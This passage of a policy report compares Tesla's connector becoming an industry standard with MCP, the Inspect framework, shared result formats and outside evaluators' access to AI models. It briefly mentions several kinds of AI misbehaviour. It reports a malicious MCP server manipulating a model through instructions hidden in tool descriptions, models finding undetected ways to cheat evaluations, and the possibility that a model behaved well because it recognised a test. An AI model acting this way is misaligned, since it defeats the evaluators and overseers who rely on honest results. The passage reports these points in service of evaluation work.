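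Tesla's published files covered the plug and its electrical behaviour but left the communication protocol open. To fast-charge other makes, Tesla adopted the messages that CCS already used. CharIN welcomed this part of the announcement. The interface that rivals later accepted therefore combined a private company's plug with a protocol written by committees. Tesla's older stations communicated with cars differently, so Tesla had to fit new electronics to many of them before other makes could charge there.

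### CharIN's objection

CharIN complained mainly that Tesla had called its design a "standard" although no standards body had examined it. CCS had gone through years of formal review, and nearly 300 member organisations were using it or investing in it. CharIN argued that any new connector, or even a mechanical improvement to CCS, should go through the same review before industry could safely adopt it.

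CharIN also warned that a late change of connector would pull engineers away from other work, because cars and chargers take three to six years to develop. It predicted that drivers would be confused and that governments might delay their investments. It urged officials not to divert public money to connectors that were not an industry standard. It also saw a significant chance that formal review would change Tesla's published design, in which case early adopters would have built to the wrong design.

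CharIN's procedural argument has merit, even though its members had worked on CCS for a decade and had an obvious interest in the outcome. A company that writes a specification alone can leave out what its competitors need and change the text whenever it likes. Tesla did not rule out either in its announcement, although it said it was working with standards bodies to make the connector a public standard.

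### The federal government chooses CCS1

The Federal Highway Administration's final rule, *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements* (28 February 2023), required a permanently attached CCS1 connector on every fast-charging port that the programme funded. The agency said it chose CCS because most of the companies and organisations that commented on the proposal supported it, and because most Tesla products were proprietary and did not serve most makes and models on sale.

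That second reason depends on what is counted, since either connector could look like the market's choice. Tesla counted cars, and most electric cars on American roads were Teslas. CharIN could point to more than 50 CCS models in the United States, and the agency's measure was makes and models.

The agency did let operators add Tesla's NACS connector to any port that also had CCS1, because Tesla had made the design available to everyone. Some commenters had opposed allowing any proprietary connectors because they thought this would split the market further. Operators could also add CHAdeMO connectors, but only with the first year's funding. Like Europe's directive, the rule set a minimum, but it applied only to stations that took federal money.

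The White House had announced the new standards two weeks earlier, along with Tesla's commitment to open at least 7,500 chargers to other makes of car by the end of 2024 (Fortune, 2023). These would include at least 3,500 Superchargers along highways, according to Utility Dive.

### Why Ford's decision changed the market

Few companies wanted the design at first. The only carmaker to adopt it quickly was Aptera, a start-up planning a three-wheeled solar car. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Supercharger Network secured NACS’ widespread adoption*, summarising a report in Automotive News, gives two reasons from Matt Teske, who runs the charging software company Chargeway: other carmakers had already committed to CCS, and many people in the industry thought it arrogant of Tesla to declare its own plug a standard.

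A carmaker also had little to gain from the plug alone. Putting a NACS inlet in a new model would cost money and cut its drivers off from CCS1 stations unless they carried an adapter. The benefit would come from access to Superchargers, but in November 2022 Tesla had said only that it looked forward to other makes charging there, and had not published terms or a date.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, approached Elon Musk after finding CCS fast charging poor on a road trip. On 25 May 2023 the two announced that Ford owners would be able to use Superchargers from early 2024, at first with an adapter, and that Ford would build NACS inlets into its new electric cars from 2025. The adapter let Ford offer Supercharger access to existing customers before it had redesigned a car.

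Even by CharIN's figures, full access to the Superchargers would have roughly doubled the number of connectors available to a driver limited to CCS, who had about 18,900 in the United States and Canada. Many drivers also considered Tesla's stations more reliable. Loren McDonald, an industry analyst quoted by Teslarati, thought carmakers were switching for the better charging experience rather than for the connector itself.

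GM followed on 8 June. Rivian, Volvo and Polestar joined before the month ended, so five carmakers committed within five weeks. Each new commitment made it harder for the others to stay out. A company that kept CCS would compete with rivals whose customers could use far more fast chargers, and it could no longer assume that the number of CCS1 stations would keep growing. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, BMW, Toyota and Volkswagen all announced the change by the end of 2023. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Dodge, did so in February 2024. Drivers gained access to Tesla's chargers later, at different times for each company.

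### SAE takes over the specification

On 27 June 2023, about a month after Ford's decision, SAE announced that it would standardise the connector. By then the question its committees in California had failed to resolve was settled, so the task force did not have to choose between two groups of members and could concentrate on writing a specification that any manufacturer could build from.

That work mattered most to the companies that make and run chargers. In autumn 2023 two associations of state officials asked the charging industry about its plans. *SAE J3400 Charging Connector* summarises the fifteen responses. Two companies already offered a NACS connector, while six were waiting for a formal standard before announcing a decision. Carmakers had been willing to commit based on a deal with Tesla, but some of their suppliers wanted a document that Tesla did not control.

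In September 2024, SAE turned its first report into a recommended practice, a more settled type of document that regulators can cite. Tesla then removed the design files from its website and directed readers to SAE's text. CharIN had warned that formal review might produce a different connector, but the recommended practice kept the shape of Tesla's plug. CharIN did get the formal process it had insisted on, although only after the market had adopted the connector.

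Federal policy moved more slowly. In March 2024 the highway agency asked for comments on adding J3400 to its requirements, and on setting performance standards for chargers instead of specifying a plug. In January 2025 a new administration ordered a pause in the programme's spending, and the agency resumed spending that August. In 2026 Atlas EV Hub reported that federally funded sites still needed at least four CCS ports before the programme would support J3400. The government had spent three years requiring the connector that carmakers were abandoning. This did little harm because the rule allowed both connectors on the same charger and millions of CCS cars remained on the road.

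### Cars and stations in 2026

Cars have switched to NACS faster than charging stations have. Tesla made 54.2% of the electric cars sold in the US in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carscoops' *America Bought Fewer EVs In Q1* (2026). CharIN's *The shift to NACS* used preliminary data from 2025 to estimate that about one in five electric cars from other makes had a built-in NACS inlet. Together these figures suggest that at least 60% of new electric cars had the inlet.

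Electrek's *US EV fast charging has entered ‘Charging 2.0’* reported in July 2026 that nearly every new electric car came with a NACS port. That was premature, as AutoTechInsight's *General Motors plans to move all EVs to native NACS charging ports* reported that most of GM's 2026 models still needed an adapter, although GM expected all its 2027 models to have the port. The 2027 Dodge Charger is due to be the first Stellantis car with one. CharIN itself now expects built-in ports to become normal within two model years. Its members still worry about the safety of adapters, the use of the same pins for AC and DC, and the lack of an agreed position for the inlet on the car.

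Most stations outside Tesla's network still use CCS1. Alvarez (2026), in *US EV fast-charging network grew to 77,776 ports in Q2*, gives figures from the data company Paren for the end of June. Tesla owned 38,733 of the country's public fast-charging ports, almost exactly half. Of the roughly 39,000 other ports, nearly three-quarters (about 29,000) had CCS and 8% (about 3,100) had NACS.

New construction also favours CCS, though less heavily. In the second quarter of 2026, CCS accounted for 70.8% of the ports that Tesla's competitors opened and NACS for 22.9%, more than double its share a year earlier. Electric Cars Report's *EVgo Accelerates NACS Rollout* (2026) says that EVgo, one of the larger operators with almost 4,000 ports, had installed nearly 100 NACS connectors by the end of 2025 and planned to have more than 500 a year later. *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth* (Lewis, 2026)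 reports that the national total had reached 80,964 ports by the end of September. North America has agreed on the connector for future cars but will run two kinds of station for years.

### How much did public money matter?

Tesla decided to publish its design and open its stations, and its rivals decided to adopt the design. Public money probably had more influence on Tesla than on its rivals.

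The timing suggests that federal funding rules influenced Tesla's decision to open its connector. Tesla published its design files five months after the highway agency proposed to fund only CCS1 stations. On the day the White House announced the final standards, Tesla promised to open 7,500 chargers to other carmakers' vehicles. Green Car Reports suggested at the time that Tesla was doing what it had to do to qualify for later rounds of funding. A subsidised CCS1 network would also have weakened one of the best reasons to buy a Tesla.

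Tesla also had other motives, since drivers of other cars bring in revenue. Musk had talked for years about sharing the Supercharger network, and Tesla had begun opening it to other makes in Europe in November 2021. Without the federal programme, Tesla might have done the same thing later, or on terms less favourable to its rivals.

The carmakers' decisions are harder to credit to the grants. The federal rule gave them a reason to keep CCS1, since every subsidised station would have it, but they moved away from it anyway. The programme also built very little while they were deciding. Even by June 2026, only about 183 of its stations had opened, according to the Congressional Research Service. *2025 Data Shows Positive Trends for U.S. EV Charging Infrastructure*, from the charging software company EV Connect, puts such stations' share of the fast-charging ports added in 2025 at only about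 3%.

Most likely, the prospect of public money helped persuade Tesla to make its offer, and everyone else accepted it to get access to the Superchargers. This weakens the claims that the market produced the standard alone and that use leads to the best design. Tesla's plug is smaller and easier to handle than CCS1, but carmakers ignored those advantages for the six months when the plug was the only thing Tesla was clearly offering.

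### What Tesla gave up and what it kept

A private design becomes safer for competitors to adopt once a neutral body controls the text of the standard. Tesla gave up that control but kept its charging stations, where it can still set prices. Lewis found that Tesla's prices for drivers of other makes without a subscription rose by 15% in the year to autumn 2026, while prices at most other networks held steady. InsideEVs reported that some competing networks were losing business as more drivers made Superchargers their default.

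The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, calculated that Tesla's share of new fast-charging installations nonetheless fell from 55% in 2023 to 30% in early 2026. A common plug makes it easier for competitors to serve Tesla drivers too. The lesson for AI is that handing over a specification limits the owner's power over the interface but does little to limit its power over what the interface connects to.

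### Four conditions for success

Four features of the Tesla case seem to have mattered:

- Tesla had a large installed base of cars and stations, so nobody had to guess whether the connector worked.
- Rivals gained something valuable by adopting it, namely access to the Superchargers.
- Tesla published a specification detailed enough for others to build from.
- A neutral body took over the specification, so rivals no longer depended on Tesla's goodwill.

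One success is not enough to establish which of these were necessary. A second case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a private design from the AI industry that spread among competitors even faster.

### The Model Context Protocol

A language model can do more with outside tools, such as a calendar, a database or a company's files. Before MCP, developers generally had to write separate code to connect each AI application to each tool. Ten applications and 100 tools could require up to 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, or 110 in total.

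Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. The owner of a tool writes a small program, called a server, that describes what the tool can do and what information it needs. An AI application connects to the server, requests the list of available tools and passes the descriptions to the model. If the model selects a tool, the application sends the request in a fixed format, and the server carries it out and returns the result. The server works the same way whichever company made the model.

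Anthropic's competitors adopted the protocol within months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April, and Microsoft built it into several products. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects.

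MCP easily met three of the conditions. Anthropic published the full specification from the start, along with free software for building servers. Rivals gained access to every tool that others had already connected. A neutral body eventually took charge of the protocol.

Hardly anyone was using MCP when Anthropic released it, however, and Anthropic had fewer users than OpenAI. Prior use mattered less than it did in charging because new designs are easier to try in software. A carmaker has to redesign a physical part and live with the result for years, so it wants proof first. A software company can add MCP in weeks, keep its existing system alongside it and drop whichever proves less useful.

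In both cases, the largest rivals adopted the design before it was under neutral control. Ford and GM committed to Tesla's connector before SAE announced that it would standardise it, and OpenAI and Google adopted MCP well before Anthropic gave it away. Neutral control was more useful for reassuring later adopters, such as the charger companies that wanted a formal standard, and for making it harder for the inventor to take the design back.

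MCP also shows a drawback of letting use come first. The original version had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was connecting to it, and Anthropic and its collaborators added one in March 2025. Soon afterwards, security researchers showed that a malicious server could manipulate a model by hiding instructions in a tool's description. Developers could add protections to MCP while it was in use, but an evaluation interface for unreleased models would leave less room for learning this way, because a company cannot recover a secret once it has leaked.

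### What evaluation access lacks

The four conditions help explain why AISI's Inspect has spread while access to models remains inconsistent. Its code is public, AISI does not compete with the evaluators who adopt it, and they gain the tests that others have written. Inspect can also connect models to tools through MCP, so an evaluator can give models from different developers the same tools.

But Inspect and MCP standardise work done after a developer has agreed to give an evaluator access. Neither determines which version of a model the evaluator receives, whether the safeguards are off, or whether the chain of thought is visible. An interface that covered those matters would have to come from a developer or gain the support of several developers, which weakens the parallel with Tesla.

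| Condition | Tesla's connector | MCP | Interface for deeper evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large installed base | Yes, before rivals joined | No, but trying it was cheap | No; each arrangement is largely separate |
| Benefit to rivals | Use of the Superchargers | Tools that others had connected | Weak or uncertain |
| Published specification | From November 2022 | From its release | No; contract terms are rarely public |
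| Neutral body | SAE, after the first large rivals had committed | Linux Foundation, after the first large rivals had adopted it | Possible hosts exist, but they have no proven design to take over |

Access arrangements for AI safety evaluation lack an installed base partly because so few organisations use them. Tesla's connector had been through millions of charging sessions, and thousands of programmers could try MCP on their own computers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and only a few organisations receive deep access to them, often for days at a time, so even the best arrangement will produce little public evidence that it works. Secrecy makes this worse, because other developers cannot copy terms they have never seen. A developer could easily fix the secrecy problem by publishing the technical description of the access it gives, with the confidential details removed.

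The benefit to rivals is harder to reproduce for AI developers. Ford's customers could see that they lacked access to Tesla's chargers, and Ford could sell more cars by getting it for them. A developer that adopted a competitor's evaluation interface would not gain access to the competitor's model or customers. It might save some engineering work, and outside evaluators might test its models sooner, but they might also find a problem that delayed a profitable release.

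Adopting a developer's design would also create a conflict of interest that charging did not have, since no one was inspecting Tesla through its own plug. If a leading AI developer designed the interface through which outsiders test it, the developer would help decide what they could see, perhaps by leaving out internal signals or recording only part of a model's output. Rivals might accept such a design because it required little of them. Wide use would then show that the interface was convenient for developers, not that it let evaluators detect danger.

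The Tesla route therefore suits request formats, logs and connections to tools, where developers lose nothing by sharing and bad designs soon become obvious. For deeper access, it would be better for an evaluator or a public institute to produce the first design than for a developer to do so. That design would also need an equivalent of the Superchargers, something that developers want and can get only by using the shared interface. A government could provide this by agreeing to accept one set of results instead of requiring several tests.

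## The case for adapters and common software

Ford could give its customers access to Tesla's Superchargers before it had built a car with Tesla's inlet, because an adapter joined the two connectors. This suggests that if adapters are cheap and safe, nobody has to choose a single interface. Owners keep the equipment they have paid for, and a bad adapter is easier to replace than a network of stations. For AI, this would mean leaving each developer's API as it is and building open software that connects any evaluator's tests to any developer's model.

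The charging history supports the case for adapters only if both sides share a protocol. Fast-charging adapters between CCS1 and NACS became simple only after both sides had adopted the same protocol.

### Why an AC adapter is simple and a DC adapter is not

J1772 and NACS connectors both have five contacts with the same functions, so an AC adapter between them only has to join each contact to its counterpart. The pilot signal passes through unchanged, and neither the car nor the station has to do anything differently.

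A DC adapter also connects metal contacts, but charging depends on a longer exchange of messages between the car and the station. The car sends its battery's limits. The station tests the insulation and raises its voltage to match the battery's, and then the car closes the switches that connect its battery to the station. The car then keeps requesting current, and the station adjusts its output to match. If the car and station use different protocols, the exchange fails before any power flows, even if the pins fit. An adapter between CHAdeMO and CCS therefore has to communicate with the car in one protocol and with the station in the other at the same time.

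Tesla's cars and stations originally exchanged these messages over CAN. The design Tesla published in 2022 instead uses the CCS messages, which travel by power-line communication, the data signal on the pilot wire. Their format comes from the German specification DIN 70121 and the international standard ISO 15118, as CharIN noted. The industry could use adapters instead of agreeing on a plug only because it had already agreed on the messages.

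### Retrofitting cars and stations

In September 2022, Tesla began selling an adapter that let its cars use CCS1 stations, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla finally launches CCS retrofit for Model 3/Y*. InsideEVs reported that the charging control unit in cars built before October 2020 could not work with the adapter, most likely because the cars lacked the chip for power-line communication.

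Tesla's website first listed a replacement unit at $450. Owners of the Model S and Model X could get one from February 2023, but owners of the cheaper Model 3 and Model Y had to wait until more than a year after the adapter's launch because Tesla missed two of its own dates. The price later fell, and Tesla's *CCS1 to NACS Adapter* page lists the adapter at $200, or $230 to $280 with the retrofit. Earlier, in Europe, the adapter for the Model S and Model X cost €170, but owners of cars built before May 2019 paid €500 for the adapter and new hardware, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla CCS Combo Adapter For Model S/X In Europe To Cost €170*.

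The new electronics in Tesla's stations had to handle both CAN and ISO 15118 so that CCS cars and older Teslas could both charge. When Tesla opened its network to Ford drivers on 29 February 2024, they could use more than 15,000 chargers, but not Tesla's oldest ones.

Tesla also tried putting the adapter in the station. In March 2023 it introduced the Magic Dock in North America, a holder with a CCS1 adapter inside. When the driver of a CCS1 car starts a session in Tesla's app, the dock releases the cable with the adapter attached, while a Tesla driver pulls out the bare NACS plug. Drivers don't have to buy an adapter or worry about whether it is safe, but every charger needs its own dock. By February 2025, only 92 sites with Tesla's third-generation chargers and 44 sites with its fourth-generation chargers had Magic Docks. Most drivers of other makes carried their own adapter instead.

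### Heat, cost and uneven support

An adapter adds another set of contacts to the circuit, and each contact produces heat equal to its resistance times the square of the current. At 48 amps, a typical maximum for home charging, a contact with a resistance of 0.1 milliohms gives off about 0.2 watts. At 500 amps it gives off 25 watts, or 50 if wear doubles the resistance. Pulling an adapter apart while current is flowing is also dangerous, because the current can arc across the gap.

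In *Electric Vehicle Charging Connector and Adapter Compatibility*, the US government's Joint Office of Energy and Transportation told drivers to use only the adapter their carmaker supplied until independently certified ones became available. In April 2025 CharIN (2025) warned that many adapters on sale lacked proper safety features and could cause shocks or fires. By then the testing organisation UL had published a safety standard, UL 2252, and manufacturers could certify their products. Also in April, SAE International published *Electric Vehicle Charging Adapter Safety and OEM-Qualified Device Designation* (2025), which covers how to judge whether an adapter is suitable. Drivers had been able to buy adapters for more than two years before these documents came out.

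Certification has not removed all the risk for drivers. In Electric Autonomy's *Certification is key when choosing an EV charging adapter* (2026), Mercedes-Benz said its warranty may not cover damage from adapters it has not approved. CharIN has asked carmakers to require certified adapters and has asked charging networks to make their stations recognise them.

In Mobility Engineering Tech's *DC Fast-Charging Adapters Are a Transition Strategy, Not a Stopgap*, Jake Glibbery of Lectron, which makes and sells adapters, gives the fullest argument for them. He cites an estimate that replacing the country's CCS and J1772 connectors would cost more than $660 million, not counting permits and lost business. He expects the change to NACS to last until at least 2031. He calculates that without adapters, many new cars could not use about 45% of public fast chargers and 96% of public AC chargers.

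The saving is smaller than it first appears, because at Tesla's retail price $660 million would buy 3.3 million DC adapters, fewer than the number of electric cars in the United States. Adapters also shift much of the cost from station owners to drivers, although only drivers who need one pay. According to Glibbery, California's air regulator has indicated that carmakers should include an adapter with new NACS models, which would shift that cost to carmakers.

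Even a good adapter doesn't work everywhere. Tesla's manual says that its CCS1 adapter may be incompatible with some stations, and that the car may receive software updates for it. Ford drivers waited nine months after Ford's announcement to get access to Tesla's Superchargers, and BMW drivers waited nearly 26 months after BMW's, although both companies' cars needed an adapter between the same two connectors. Much of the delay must therefore have come from something other than the plug's shape, such as software, adapter supply or business arrangements.

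### How Inspect separates a test from a model

Translating between interfaces is much cheaper in software than in hardware. Every CHAdeMO adapter needs its own electronics, but once somebody has written code to translate between two APIs, everyone can copy it for free. Open evaluation frameworks use such code to wrap each developer's API in a common set of commands.

AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. An evaluation in Inspect is a "task" with three parts, which AISI's *Inspect* documentation describes:

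- The dataset holds the samples, usually a prompt and either the ideal answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver produces an answer. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer grades the answer by comparing text, asking a model to judge it or applying the evaluator's own rule.

The model is not part of the task, which is why an evaluator can switch models just by changing a name in the command.

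One of AISI's examples is a hacking exercise. Its dataset describes a computer system with a secret string of text, called a flag, hidden in it. The solver is an agent loop, in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. The model may submit up to three answers, and the scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's code away from the evaluator's machines. An evaluator can try a different agent design by replacing only the solver. Inspect can also run developers' own agents, such as Claude Code and Codex.

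A fourth component, the model provider, is the adapter. According to AISI's *Model APIs*, each provider has a function that receives the conversation so far, the available tools and the settings. The function converts them into the developer's native format, sends the request and converts the reply back into Inspect's format. It can also save the raw request and response, so an evaluator can check whether the conversion changed anything. Inspect comes with more than 20 providers. Many smaller companies have copied the format of OpenAI's API, so one generic provider can connect to all of them (AISI's *Model Providers* lists both kinds).

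By 2026 other organisations were building on Inspect as well as running tests in it. METR's platform Hawk runs Inspect evaluations on cloud computers, and AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also includes a Hugging Face tool for running tests on Hugging Face's hardware. Another extension, Anthropic's Petri, tests hypotheses about a model's alignment. More than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by the time AISI published *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research argued that the benefits compound as more developers use the same framework, because they want similar features and can share tasks. NAAIMES recommends using a framework such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot because it reduces errors in one-off code and helps others repeat the work.

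### A shared format for results

Even when evaluators run tests the same way, their results are still scattered among papers, leaderboards and incompatible log files. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a shared format for recording them. Each record is a single structured file that lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores and what they mean. A separate file can hold every prompt and answer, including an agent's tool calls. Converters produce these files automatically from the logs of Inspect and two other frameworks, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness.

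By May 2026, the project had collected results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks and found 31 reporting formats among them. In one example, different groups had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, on the same knowledge test, MMLU. The difference came from the harness. The shared database keeps both results and lists their settings, so readers can see why the scores differ.

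The format can also expose a mismatch of units. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average prediction loss per unit of text. Some programs use tokens as the unit and others use words. Batzner and colleagues calculated perplexity both ways from the same total loss for Llama-2-7B and got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A table that labelled both numbers "perplexity" would falsely suggest a difference between models.

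A shared format cannot recover information that nobody recorded. The service or software that ran the model was missing or marked unknown in 98% of the database's rows. This is partly because about 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often leave such details out. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran tests that HELM's maintainers had published, they found that one model's official answers to a reasoning test were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. Records can reveal a discrepancy like this, but they cannot always show its cause.

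Inconsistent names also cause problems. The project's list of its most-tested models includes the same model twice, as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 runs and as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a further layer of software that maps different names for a model, benchmark or metric to a single one.

### Sixty integrations or seventeen

Suppose five developers each have their own API and 12 evaluators each have their own testing software. For every evaluator to test every developer's models, they would need 5 × 12 = 60 integrations. As with MCP, a common layer reduces this to one adapter for each API and one connection for each evaluator, or 5 + 12 = 17.

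Without a common layer, *n* developers and *m* evaluators need *nm* integrations. With one, they need *n* + *m*. A sixth developer would add 12 integrations without the layer and one with it. If all five developers change their APIs, somebody has to update 60 integrations without the layer but only five adapters with it.

Sixty is the maximum. The actual number is lower because few evaluators test every developer's models and some companies copy OpenAI's format. Still, this is the strongest argument for common software, and it doesn't depend on developers agreeing to anything, because AISI could write an adapter for each public API without asking the companies to change their code.

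### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation includes the number of connections but not the features each one supports. A test that has to run unchanged on five models can use only the features that all five APIs offer. AISI's *inspect_ai.model* reference lists which settings work with which providers, and some of the gaps affect safety testing. The last column below covers models that evaluators download and run themselves with vLLM, a free program for running models.

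| Setting in Inspect | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seed, to help repeat a run | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Making chosen tokens more or less likely | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on the number of reasoning tokens | No | Yes | No | No |
| Probabilities of the tokens in the prompt | No | No | No | Yes |

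Basic settings such as the maximum length of an answer have no such restrictions. But an evaluator who needs token probabilities, one of the signals in grey-box access, cannot get them from Claude by writing a better adapter. Inspect lets evaluators use a feature that only one company offers, but then the test no longer runs the same way on every model.

The framework lm-evaluation-harness makes the opposite trade-off. It requires every model adapter to supply the probability of given text as well as newly generated text. This allows tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to several possible answers, but those tests cannot run through an API that returns only generated text. A framework can support the features that most APIs share, or it can require more and cover fewer models. Neither choice adds features to an API, and access to a model's internals is even harder to get.

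Shared code also spreads mistakes. AISI's release notes include a fix for a bug that cut off long Gemini responses at an output limit. A model whose answers are cut off will usually score worse, which can look like a weakness in the model. If 12 evaluators had each written their own code, one would probably have got a different score and looked for the reason, but with a common adapter, all 12 could report the same wrong score. Once someone finds such a bug, though, a single fix corrects it for everyone.

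The tests themselves need checking too. In September 2025, users at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, told the maintainers of Inspect's companion library that some of the ready-made evaluations crashed, according to the maintainers' funding application on Manifund. Others ran but gave misleading results, because a tool was badly configured or the model had found an undetected way to cheat. Users were doing their own quality checks and duplicating one another's work. Independent laboratories can now test charging adapters against the UL 2252 standard, but evaluation software seems to have no equivalent, so each evaluator has to decide how far to trust the shared code.

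The common layer reduces the number of integrations but not the number of permissions. The 12 evaluators may still need up to 60 separate agreements with the five developers to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

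## The case that permission matters more than the plug

An evaluator with perfect software still needs the developer's consent. On one view, outside evaluators mainly lack rights, information and time, and a common interface would provide none of these. EV charging offers a fairly clear test of this view, because carmakers adopted Tesla's connector and their drivers gained access to Tesla's stations on different dates.

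### From adopting the plug to using the network

| Company | Announced the switch to NACS | Superchargers opened to its drivers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 25 May 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 9 months |
| Rivian | 21 June 2023 | 18 March 2024 | 9 months |
| GM | 8 June 2023 | 18 September 2024 | 15 months |
| Hyundai | 5 October 2023 | 25 March 2025 | 18 months |
| Honda | 18 August 2023 | 22 July 2025 | 23 months |
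| Volkswagen | 19 December 2023 | 18 November 2025 | 23 months |
| Stellantis | 8 February 2024 | 19 March 2026 | 25 months |
| BMW | 17 October 2023 | 10 December 2025 | 26 months |

By March 2026, 17 companies had adopted the connector and gained access, after a median wait of about 18 and a half months. They had all announced the switch within nine months of one another, but Tesla took just over two years to admit them all. This looks like a queue, since companies that announced later mostly waited longer. At least one wait was planned, since Ford drivers gained access on the schedule that Ford (2023) had announced.

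Part of the wait was technical. CleanTechnica's *If You Are Waiting For Access To The Tesla Supercharger Network* (2024), based on New York Times reporting, describes three steps. Tesla and each carmaker updated the software in their chargers and cars, Tesla supplied adapters, and the carmaker later built the new inlet into its cars. GM expected to finish the software work in spring 2024 but didn't. Volkswagen missed its summer 2025 target and blamed "technical challenges", according to Electrek. InsideEVs' *VW EVs Are Finally Getting Access To Tesla Superchargers* described the problems as both bureaucratic and technical.

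Adapters were scarce too. Ford drivers officially had access to Tesla's Superchargers from February 2024, but InsideEVs reported that some owners who expected an adapter in June or July had to wait until September. Ford could have bought adapters from another supplier, but those would have needed long testing and approval.

Tesla made matters worse in April 2024 by firing nearly all of the roughly 500 people who ran its charging business, though it later rehired some. In TTNews' *Tesla Slow to Make Its Chargers Accessible to Other EVs*, Brent Gruber of the market-research firm J.D. Power said many of those fired had been working with other carmakers on the change.

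Commercial agreement was a separate obstacle. In August 2024, more than 14 months after GM had announced its switch, the company said it was still working with Tesla "to finalize an agreement". GM drivers gained access the following month.

Stellantis is the clearest example of the commercial part on its own. When it adopted the connector, Stellantis (2024) mentioned neither Tesla nor the Superchargers. Electrek's *Stellantis finally adopt NACS, but there’s no deal with Tesla* (2024) pointed out that a company needs no deal with Tesla to use a connector that SAE has standardised. Stellantis was counting instead on Ionna, a charging network it was building with six other carmakers. Stellantis (2025) announced Supercharger access on 18 November 2025, and drivers gained access four months later (Stellantis, 2026).

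So 21 of the 25 months passed before Stellantis announced any arrangement with Tesla. Some of the technical work may have started before the announcement. Stellantis also sold few electric cars in America in early 2024, so it had less reason to hurry than Ford. Even so, the connector clearly did not cause the delay.

Some observers suspected that Elon Musk was stalling because access to Superchargers helped his rivals sell cars. The Autopian's *Tesla Got Other Automakers To Adopt Its Charger Design* also considered more innocent explanations, such as the layoffs, and found no way to tell which was true. Whatever the reason, drivers had to wait, because their carmakers had committed to Tesla's design and Tesla still controlled when their cars could use Superchargers.

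Ford drivers in 2024 had a CCS1 inlet rather than Tesla's, but they could use Superchargers with an adapter because Ford had an agreement with Tesla. Stellantis had chosen Tesla's connector but had no agreement, so its drivers could use only the hundred or so Tesla stations with a Magic Dock. For Michigan Public's *Tesla won the plug war* (2024), an NPR reporter drove a Rivian with an adapter through Pennsylvania and Ohio, and found that Superchargers tripled the number of 150-kilowatt chargers available on one seven-hour stretch.

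The connector still played a part in getting permission, because adopting it was part of what a carmaker offered in exchange for access. When Ford and Tesla announced their deal, Tesla's head of charging welcomed Ford owners and drivers of other cars "who adopt NACS". The charging evidence therefore shows that a common plug is not enough to get access, though it can matter in the negotiation.

### What evaluators receive

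Most AI evaluators are closer to Stellantis's position in 2024 than to Ford's. They can easily connect to a model, but have no agreement giving them more access than the public has. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors had the same access as ordinary users. A few had early or privileged access, usually through a black-box API. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for this access and sometimes for money. Most assessments tested a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

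Government institutes have had better access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. The institutes also learned how the safeguards worked and what their known weaknesses were. In 2026, METR also had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than a member of the public could get.

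Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Apollo saw low rates of deception but could not be sure the model was honest, since it might have behaved well because it recognised the test. Investigating that possibility takes more experiments, and so more days.

AISI has described how long its own work takes, in an account from before its change of name in February 2025. It sorts tests into three tiers:

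- Light tests are automated and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as devising new attacks and reading individual transcripts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests add full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes trials that measure how much the model helps people. They can take several weeks.

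A worrying result in one tier is supposed to trigger the next. An evaluator with less than a week of access could run the automated tests and find something alarming, but would have no time to follow it up.

Better software would help only a little. Suppose an evaluator has five working days with a model and spends one of them connecting its tests. A perfect connector would raise the time for testing from four days to five. Extending access to 20 working days would raise it to 19, even with the old connector. Apollo and AISI both use Inspect, so they can already get much of the benefit of common software.

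Developers do have reasons for short evaluation windows. Longer ones take more staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before release, so evaluators who start early may test a different version from the one the public gets.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate model access from model information and time, so that evaluators and developers can say exactly what an offer includes. Without that separation, a developer could describe its access as deep because it allowed fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples), even if it gave evaluators only three days and no documents.

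In their taxonomy, information covers training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's own evaluations and its safeguards. Disclosure on each subject can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's own evaluations, minimal disclosure is an assertion about the results. OpenAI gave METR such an assertion in 2025, when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure adds the full reports and transcripts.

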